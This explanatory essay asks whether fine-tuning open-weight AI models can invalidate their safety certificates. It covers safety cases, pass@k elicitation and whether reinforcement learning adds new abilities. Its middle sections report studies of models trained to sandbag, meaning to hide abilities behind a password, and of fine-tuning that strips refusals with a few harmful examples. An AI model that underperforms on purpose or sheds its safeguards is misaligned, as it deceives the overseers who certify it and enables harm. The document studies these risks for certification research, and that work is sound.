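# Can fine-tuning make an open-weight AI model capable enough to outgrow its safety certification?

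## What does a safety certificate for an open-weight model cover, and how can others change the model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. A safety certification is a finding by the developer, an auditor or a public authority that a model meets a stated safety standard. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer controls whether the model in use is still the one the certifier examined. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because a third party (the modifier) can train the released model (the base model) into a new one (a derivative) that no certifier has seen. Regulators and developers therefore need to know whether a finding about the base model still holds for its derivatives.

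A common view is that further training with little computing power can change how a model behaves, but making it more capable takes computing power that few third parties have.

### Weights, pretraining and post-training

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process of correction in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that it does better. The resulting weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them, along with standard software and enough hardware, can continue training from where the developer stopped.

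Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the model to follow instructions, reason through problems in steps and refuse certain requests. Engineers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. Here it means whatever model a modifier starts from, which has usually been through both stages.

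Post-training needs much less computing power than pretraining. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

Public release gives users all of this. Researchers can study the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to anyone, and small teams can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. In exchange, the developer gives up control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that companies hosting their own models use filters to block dangerous questions and answers, but a user who holds the weights can leave the filters out. They also compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back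 to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Licences are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

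### How a modifier trains a model further

Fine-tuning, in the broad sense used here, is any further training of a released model. It takes several forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples of the task, such as questions paired with good answers. Bengio and colleagues' example is a general model that someone trains further on a large collection of radiological images.
- Continued pretraining feeds the model more raw text or code, often from one field, by the same method as the original training.
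- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.
- Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, though the method needs a teacher that already exists.

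A certifier also has to account for changes people can make without altering the weights, such as giving the model a web browser or writing software that lets it work through long tasks as an agent.

The same training method can serve different purposes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that accompanied gpt-oss, distinguishes training a model to stop refusing from training it to be better at something dangerous. The study used reinforcement learning for both. The first changes the model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do when asked, and the second changes its capability, meaning the best it can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it.

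What does reveal something is the amount of computation. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model trains on. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more.

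Training a model with 10 billion parameters (N) on 1 trillion tokens (D) takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a modifier then trains the same model on another 1 billion tokens, that takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the original. This share is just the ratio of the token counts, because N cancels out. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, N should count only that fraction. In RL, the model also has to generate attempts to be scored, and 6ND leaves out the compute for generating them.

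### Two grounds for a certificate

Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same format for advanced AI. It says the developer should state which later changes, including fine-tuning, the safety case covers and which would require a new one. A company can act on that when it changes its own model, but the developer of an open-weight model will never hear about most of the changes other people make.

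*Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument that a model is safe: it is unable to cause harm (inability), it is prevented from causing harm (control), it does not cause harm even though it could (trustworthiness), or an adviser vouches for it (deference). Public release weakens most of these. A modifier can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, which undermines control, and can retrain the weights that hold the model's dispositions, which undermines trustworthiness. Deference only passes the question to an adviser, who needs some other ground for judging the model safe.

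For an open-weight model, then, two grounds remain worth separating. A certifier who issues an inability certificate has found that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A certifier who issues a safeguard certificate has found that the model could do serious harm but that its refusals or other protections prevent it. The sample wording in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) shows how differently the two treat modification. Its claim of inability holds "regardless of how it is modified or used". Its claim of control comes with the assumptions that nobody will modify the system so as to unlock its dangerous capabilities and that nobody will steal the weights. A developer who publishes the weights has given up both assumptions on the day of release. (The same work files trained refusals alongside inability, as something intrinsic to the model. That may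 do for a closed model. For an open one, refusals belong with the safeguards.)

OpenAI's finding on gpt-oss is a real and unusually careful example of the inability ground. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports OpenAI's test of whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI trained adversarial versions itself, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they fell short of High. The finding therefore extends to derivatives, within limits that Wallace and colleagues set out. They assumed a modifier with technical skill, good data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

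### Removing refusals needs no gain in capability

Fine-tuning can invalidate a safeguard certificate without making the model more capable, by removing its refusals. To do this to gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to near 0%, while scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Refusals had hidden what the released model could do on one of their biology tests, where it scored zero because it would not answer.

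Disabling a model's safeguards does not require the expertise of OpenAI's engineers. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that were fine-tuned for that purpose. Some modifiers weaken safeguards unintentionally. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training.

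Researchers are trying to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues treat as an open problem. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it onerous. The most promising defence is to remove harmful material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can resist adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. When this filtering works, it does so by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, so a certifier who relies on it is again claiming that the model lacks a capability, rather than that it will refuse to use one.

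A safeguard certificate for an open-weight model can thus become invalid even if the model's abilities don't change. Whether fine-tuning can raise those abilities matters mainly for inability certificates. Removing the model's refusals doesn't invalidate these certificates, provided that the certifier measured what the model can do without refusals.

### The argument under test

The case for trusting such a certificate after release has four premises:

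1. The certificate rests on capability: the certifier found the model too weak to do serious harm, whatever it might be willing to do.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes only behaviour.
3. Raising capability takes compute comparable to the original training.
4. Regulators can treat the few who have that much compute as developers in their own right.

If all four premises hold, the original finding covers every derivative that an ordinary modifier could make, and the remaining derivatives come from organisations that need their own certificates. Each premise can fail separately, and the damage depends on which one fails.

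If the certificate rests on safeguards, its other premises may be true and still give no protection, because someone modifying the model doesn't need to make it more capable. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will eventually have to rely on safeguards. If capabilities keep growing, models will cross the dangerous thresholds, and developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry when it released gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so that argument may soon fail for open-weight models in biology and chemistry too.

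If ordinary fine-tuning raises capability as well as changing behaviour, a test of the released weights understates what fine-tuned versions can do. The certifier would have to train the model before testing it, as OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues attribute their fine-tuned model's better biology scores partly to lost refusals and partly to a real increase in ability. Separating the two effects requires special measures, such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. There are still good reasons to doubt that the gains would be large. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A gain also doesn't necessarily invalidate a certificate, since a model far below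 the threshold can improve a good deal and still be too weak to do serious harm.

The premise about compute could fail even if everyday fine-tuning is innocuous, because a less common method, perhaps distillation from a much stronger teacher or a long run of RL, might produce a serious gain with a few per cent of the original compute. Many more organisations could then produce models that outgrow their certificates, and a rule that covers only very large training runs would not apply to them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for example, a modifier takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

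Making a model more capable may be expensive, but regulators may be unable to reach those who can pay for it. Williams and colleagues describe modifiers as spread across the globe and ranging from individuals to multinational corporations, with malicious actors among them. Compute costs would reduce their number, but the organisations that could still pay might work in countries without such rules, or not disclose what they had trained. The certificate would still be accurate for nearly all derivatives, but not for the strongest. If even one of these organisations published its weights, everyone else could have the stronger model without paying to train it.

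## How can a change in behaviour be told apart from a gain in capability?

Suppose a modifier fine-tunes an open-weight model and its score on a biology test rises from 20% to 50%. The model may have refused some of the questions before the training. It may have known the answers already but given them in a format that the marking software couldn't read. Or the training may have taught it some biology. A certifier can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. More careful testing of the original model would have uncovered answers that it refused or misformatted, but not biology that it didn't yet know.

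### Behaviour, capability and elicitation

A model's behaviour (what it tends to do) can fall well short of its capability (the best it can do). Elicitation means bringing out a capability the model already has but doesn't show by default, for example with a better prompt, repeated attempts or a little fine-tuning.

A test score depends on whether the model is willing and able to answer, whether the tester asks in a way that brings out the ability, and partly on chance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed question as a missing capability, since the wording may be ambiguous, the model may have produced an unlucky answer, or the software may have misread a correct one. It defines capability as a stable pattern over many similar questions.

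What it means for a model to be "able" to do something is less settled than everyday use of the word suggests. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that a whole field of testing had grown up without anyone examining the concept of capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer a working definition in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. On their account, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. In their example of translating French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English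 dictionary isn't.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction may be adequate for a closed model. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its certifier has to count modest fine-tuning among the reasonable means of elicitation. That makes latent and absent capabilities harder to tell apart, because a training set can also serve the same purpose as the dictionary.

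### Counting attempts

Repeated attempts are a cheap way to check whether a model could already do something before anyone trained it further. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

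pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts can already solve it, though it needs 50 attempts on average. Over 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If fine-tuning raises the single-attempt success rate to 60%, that chance rises to almost 100%, and the average number of attempts needed falls to fewer than two. An evaluator who lets each model try only once will nearly always see the original fail and will usually see the fine-tuned model succeed, which looks like a new ability.

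| Success per attempt before training | Success per attempt after training | Chance of a success in 100 attempts before | Chance of a success in 100 attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 60% | 0 | almost 100% |

If p is zero, pass@k is zero for every k, so a rise from zero would be the clearest sign of a new ability. But no finite number of attempts can show that p is zero. An evaluator who sees 200 failures in a row can't rule out a success rate of 1.5%, because a model with that rate would still fail all 200 attempts about one time in twenty. A model with a success rate of 0.01% would almost certainly fail 100 attempts out of 100, but it would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by fixing a computing budget and sorting problems into three groups: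 those the model has effectively no chance of solving within that budget, those it solves reliably, and those in between, where a right answer may be a lucky guess.

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious way is to run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and use c/n in place of p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this gives too low a figure on average. (Overestimates and underestimates of p don't cancel out, because (1 − p)^k is a curve and not a straight line.) The paper's alternative, which evaluators now commonly use, needs at least k attempts and is

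pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed. With five attempts, one success and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs. Six of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 40%. The obvious method gives 36%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all the problems in the test, as *PythonSaga* (2024) sets out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a practical advantage: a single batch of 200 attempts yields pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 together.

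A certifier needs to know which problems a model can solve at all, and an average single-attempt score can hide this. A model that solves each problem in 2% of attempts has the same 2% average as one that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest. However, the first model's pass@100 is 87%, while the second's is still 2%.

Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing will almost certainly hit the right answer within 100 attempts, so a high pass@100 there is no evidence of ability. Pass@k also counts correct answers that the user may be unable to recognise. A programmer can test 100 candidate programs and keep the one that works, but someone following laboratory instructions has no such quick check. For that person, a model that is right once in 50 attempts may be close to useless, while one that is right 60%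 of the time could be a serious help. Training that only makes a model succeed more often at something it could already do can therefore make it considerably more dangerous.

### Does post-training only bring out what pretraining put there?

A well-known view among researchers is that most fine-tuning is elicitation. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Their evidence was LIMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA that they fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024).

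Human judges may reward style as well as substance, though, and the hypothesis has done worse on tests with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on growing numbers of examples. Scores kept improving along a power law, with each doubling of the examples bringing a similar proportional improvement. The models also became better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

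*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a pretrained model only the shallow part of what post-training teaches, defined as whatever retraining the output layer alone can achieve. That was enough to reproduce safe behaviour, but the model still fell short of the fully post-trained version on school mathematics and knowledge questions. This split matches the common view of fine-tuning rather well.

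The result depends on that definition of "shallow", which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reject as arbitrary. They measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs well. For a task T and a target score δ, they define C(T_δ) as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score, and C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest such program that may also use a model's weights θ. The program has to contain whatever adapts the model, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

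I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Some of their programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is too little data to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Untrained weights were far less useful. The best score the researchers could reach with a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

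These findings support a weaker hypothesis than the one Zhou and colleagues stated. The best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from SmolLM3, a smaller model, rose from 58.4% to 82.8% with full post-training. That is a large gain to attribute to style, though the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a little information can take a model to a high score without taking it to the highest possible one. That is fair, but a certifier may worry about those last few points. They also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a short program isn't necessarily easy to find.

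Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging open-weight releases by the same measure. If a model holds little information about a dangerous task, publishing its weights does little to make the task easier. The measure is an attractive way to define what an inability certificate should establish, but nobody can calculate it. The shortest program is uncomputable even with the model, and researchers can't estimate it well without the model. The hardest case for any version of the hypothesis is a long run of reinforcement learning, where researchers disagree about whether training adds abilities or only makes the model more likely to use abilities it already has.

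### Models trained to hide an ability

When an ordinary model's score rises after fine-tuning, a researcher doesn't know what the model could already do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor programs of Pythia-1B unless it saw the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results with how the models performed when given it.

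Very little training brought the abilities back. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and fine-tuning sometimes restored abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. In a simplified experiment with very small models, recovering an ability took two to four times as much data if it had been hidden from the start of training, but this was still a small amount. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that a few examples are enough.

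Two of the failures bear on certification. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a mediocre model lifted the locked model above that teacher but often left it far below its full hidden ability. A certifier with poor examples would therefore underestimate the model. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, marking each attempt only as right or wrong. This recovered most of the programming ability but struggled on mathematics, where the locked model imitated one so weak that it hardly ever found a correct solution. Such training can reinforce only successes that occur, so it may miss an ability with p close to zero.

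Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than those in Greenblatt and colleagues' models. The researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into the models, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success against an easily unlocked model may show only that the ability was poorly hidden. That study built models that resist both prompting and training better than earlier ones. It also warns that a low score may mean the model has lost the ability altogether, leaving nothing to recover.

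Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could tell hidden ability from ordinary improvement. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose (known as sandbagging), and another team had to identify which ones. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests restored none of it, so refusing harmful requests and sandbagging are evidently separate behaviours.

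The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on a test of hard science questions after a single demonstration, and another gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on one programming example. A sandbagging model called Oak rose by about 35 points on a hacking exercise, although its password unlocked only 13, so deliberate hiding cannot account for the other 22. A single worked example is unlikely to teach that much hacking, so the model most likely had further ability that neither its makers nor its password had brought out. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training scored highest, which probably inflated the gains somewhat.

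In noughts and crosses, most of the fine-tuned models' scores rose to almost 100% because the opponent always played the same way. A model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration, so the higher score doesn't show that it had learned to play.

### When only the refusals change

Removing refusals is the clearest case of a change in behaviour alone. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief, describes research in which ten harmful training examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful requests. The training cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune. Both models complied with many kinds of request that the ten examples hadn't covered. The brief concludes that the training revealed what the models could already do, and ten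 examples do seem too few to have taught them so much.

A certifier would still want willingness and knowledge measured separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* for Llama and Qwen models of many sizes. They tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for expertise relevant to weapons, and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if its most likely reply was a refusal. They tested willingness with a separate set of openly dangerous requests.

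Stripping the safeguards from the Llama models barely changed their scores for biological knowledge, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. But compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply knowledge by compliance to get a rough index of how dangerous a model is in use. For example, a model with 85% knowledge and 5% compliance scores about 0.04, and the same model at 95% compliance scores about 0.81.

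With refusals in place, the index stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the Llama models, whatever their size. Without refusals, the index rose with size because larger models contained more knowledge. The researchers call the difference in the index between the two versions the safety gap, and it also widened with size in the Qwen family. A certifier who tested only the released versions would have judged most of the large models about as safe as the small ones.

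The index is crude because it assumes that a model's knowledge on harmless questions carries over to dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that it will overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions. Some damage also did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. On harmless trivia that required written answers, some of the altered models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in the larger models. Fine-tuning for behaviour can evidently either reduce capability or leave it unchanged.

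### How far the distinction holds

It is debatable whether a model has an ability so deeply hidden that no practical effort would elicit it. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, it does if some reasonable prompt would work, even one that nobody will ever find. They acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that a model *lacks* a capability. Taken literally, "possible with enough attempts" is an even worse standard, because even an untrained network could then do nearly everything. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, including any correct proof short enough to write down.

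A usable definition therefore has to specify a budget of money, data and skill. An ability that costs $10 million to bring out is absent for a modifier with $100,000, whatever the weights contain. That seems right for judging the danger on the day of release, but it is less safe as a forecast, because an ability can become much cheaper to elicit when somebody finds a better prompt and posts it online. The half-kilobyte program that raised Olmo 3 to 72% on school mathematics may have taken a lot of work to find, but anyone can copy it. A certifier with reason to suspect a latent ability should assume that others may bring it out later, even if today's methods fail.

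A regulator also may not need to know whether behaviour or capability changed if the usable danger is the same. In Dombrowski and colleagues' index, doubling compliance has the same effect as doubling knowledge. A certifier who only needs to know whether any derivative within a given budget would cross a danger threshold can train the model as hard as that budget allows and measure the result, without separating the causes of the gain. Taylor and colleagues recommend a similar approach to sandbagging because they found it easier to remove by training than to detect.

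Whether a gain was elicited or taught still affects how long the measurement stays valid. Elicitation can only bring out abilities already in the released weights, so a certifier can look for them before release, and later attempts face the same limit. A taught gain depends on what the modifier adds, and better data, more compute or a stronger teacher may become available years after certification. The cause also affects who is at fault. If the ability was already in the weights, the developer released it and the certifier missed it, but if a modifier added it, both may have done their work properly.

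## Can further training give a model abilities it did not have?

Someone who wants to give an open-weight model a new ability can train it by trial and error on tasks (reinforcement learning, or RL) or on more text (continued pretraining). Distillation can also add abilities, but only those a teacher model already has. Few researchers doubt that continued pretraining can teach a model things it didn't know, but there has been disagreement since 2025 about whether RL can.

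### How reinforcement learning changes a model

In most of the recent work, software checks the answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, usually 8 or 16.
2. The software gives each answer a mark, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training algorithm compares each mark with the average for the group.
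4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, give its central formula:

Aᵢ = (vᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Here vᵢ is the mark for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Aᵢ, the "advantage", sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight are right.

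Easy problems quickly stop being useful for training. When Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 mathematics problems, it soon solved more than half of them on every attempt, and later about three-quarters. That left only about 3,000 problems it could still learn from.

A model may never learn from hard problems in reinforcement learning because it so rarely solves them. If it solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a success. Even 20 passes through the training set, or 160 attempts, would give only about a 15% chance of at least one success. This is why many researchers say that reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model already produces occasionally.

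However, the success rate can rise during training, because the model uses the same weights for every problem, and practice on one can help with another. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1%, too low for RL to use. If easier problems then teach the model to get each step right half the time, the chance rises to 12.5%, and about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. RL can then train on the hard problem directly, and learning to solve it may make a harder one solvable often enough to train on. This doesn't work if the model can't do one of the steps at all, because its chance of solving the whole problem is then zero, however good it becomes at the other steps.

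### Why continued pretraining can add knowledge

In continued pretraining, the text supplies the right answer, so the model doesn't have to find it. Suppose a passage names a newly elected mayor, and the model assigns that name a probability of p. Training on the passage raises the name's score in proportion to 1 − p. In the simplest kind of RL, where the answer is a single word, the average increase is proportional to p(1 − p), because the model must produce the name before it can be rewarded. If p is one in a million, the increase from the text is close to its maximum, and the average increase from RL is about a millionth of that. Training on a few passages could teach the model the name, while in RL it would take about a million attempts for the model to produce the name once.

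Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model on answers from outside it. Continued pretraining usually uses far more outside text, so it can cover a whole field.

The two methods can also work together. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Each problem was a chain of calculations set in a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, they covered one story setting thoroughly in pretraining but included only very simple problems from another, with two calculations each. They then used both settings equally in RL.

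When the second setting was absent from pretraining, or made up only 0.1% of it, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 calculations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%. The pretraining problems in the second setting could all be easy, as long as there were enough of them for RL to build on. A modifier could presumably supply the missing 1% through continued pretraining, though Zhang and colleagues varied the original pretraining instead.

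In another experiment, the researchers did test continued pretraining, which they call mid-training. They started with base models trained on problems with 2 to 10 calculations, then split a fixed compute budget in different ways between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 calculations. On problems with 15 to 20 calculations, which neither method had trained on, a combination of the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. The largest mid-training run used 1 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the original pretraining.

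Some evidence also comes from full-sized models. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who gave Meta's Llama models extra training on structured reasoning text. Llama models normally respond less well to RL than Qwen models, but after this training they did about as well as stronger Qwen models. Both studies concern reasoning skills, and neither measures how many new facts a model can absorb.

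### The evidence that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the base models they started from. For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also tested programming and problems with images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests, rather than judging them only on single attempts.

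With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better, and two of them led by nearly 30% on a competition test. But after tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could.

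A model is more likely to reach a right answer by luck when it gets many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one correct answer was soundly reasoned. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the result.

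Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL-trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, because the base models gave those answers a high probability. This part of the evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found much the same on easier problems. It picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong with its most likely answer before RL, but got right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Much of the improvement from RL came from better formatting, although longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

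RL may stay so close to the base model's abilities because it changes the model so little. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to predict fine-tuned models' output by extrapolating in a straight line from the base model. The predictions were almost exact for four models trained with RL, with errors of 0.04 to 0.13 on their measure, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on worked examples. This doesn't show that RL always changes models so little, since the models had different training data and probably very different amounts of training.

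### New skills from old ones

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from tasks that researchers invented so that they could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters or putting marks around each letter. They gave the functions meaningless names and taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each one did. They then used RL to train the model on problems that applied two functions in a row, without showing it any worked solutions.

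The model became better at longer combinations than it had practised, built from functions that the RL stage hadn't used. Its accuracy on three functions in a row rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. RL also raised pass@k on difficult combinations that the original model had almost never solved, even with many attempts. A model trained with RL on single functions alone reached about 90% on those but stayed close to zero on three or more. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the same two-function problems barely helped with three functions either, so practice with combinations wasn't enough without RL.

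Part of the skill carried over to a different task. One model had separately learned the basic operations of Countdown, a number puzzle, but had never practised combining them. After RL on combined string functions, it solved 35% of Countdown problems with three operations.

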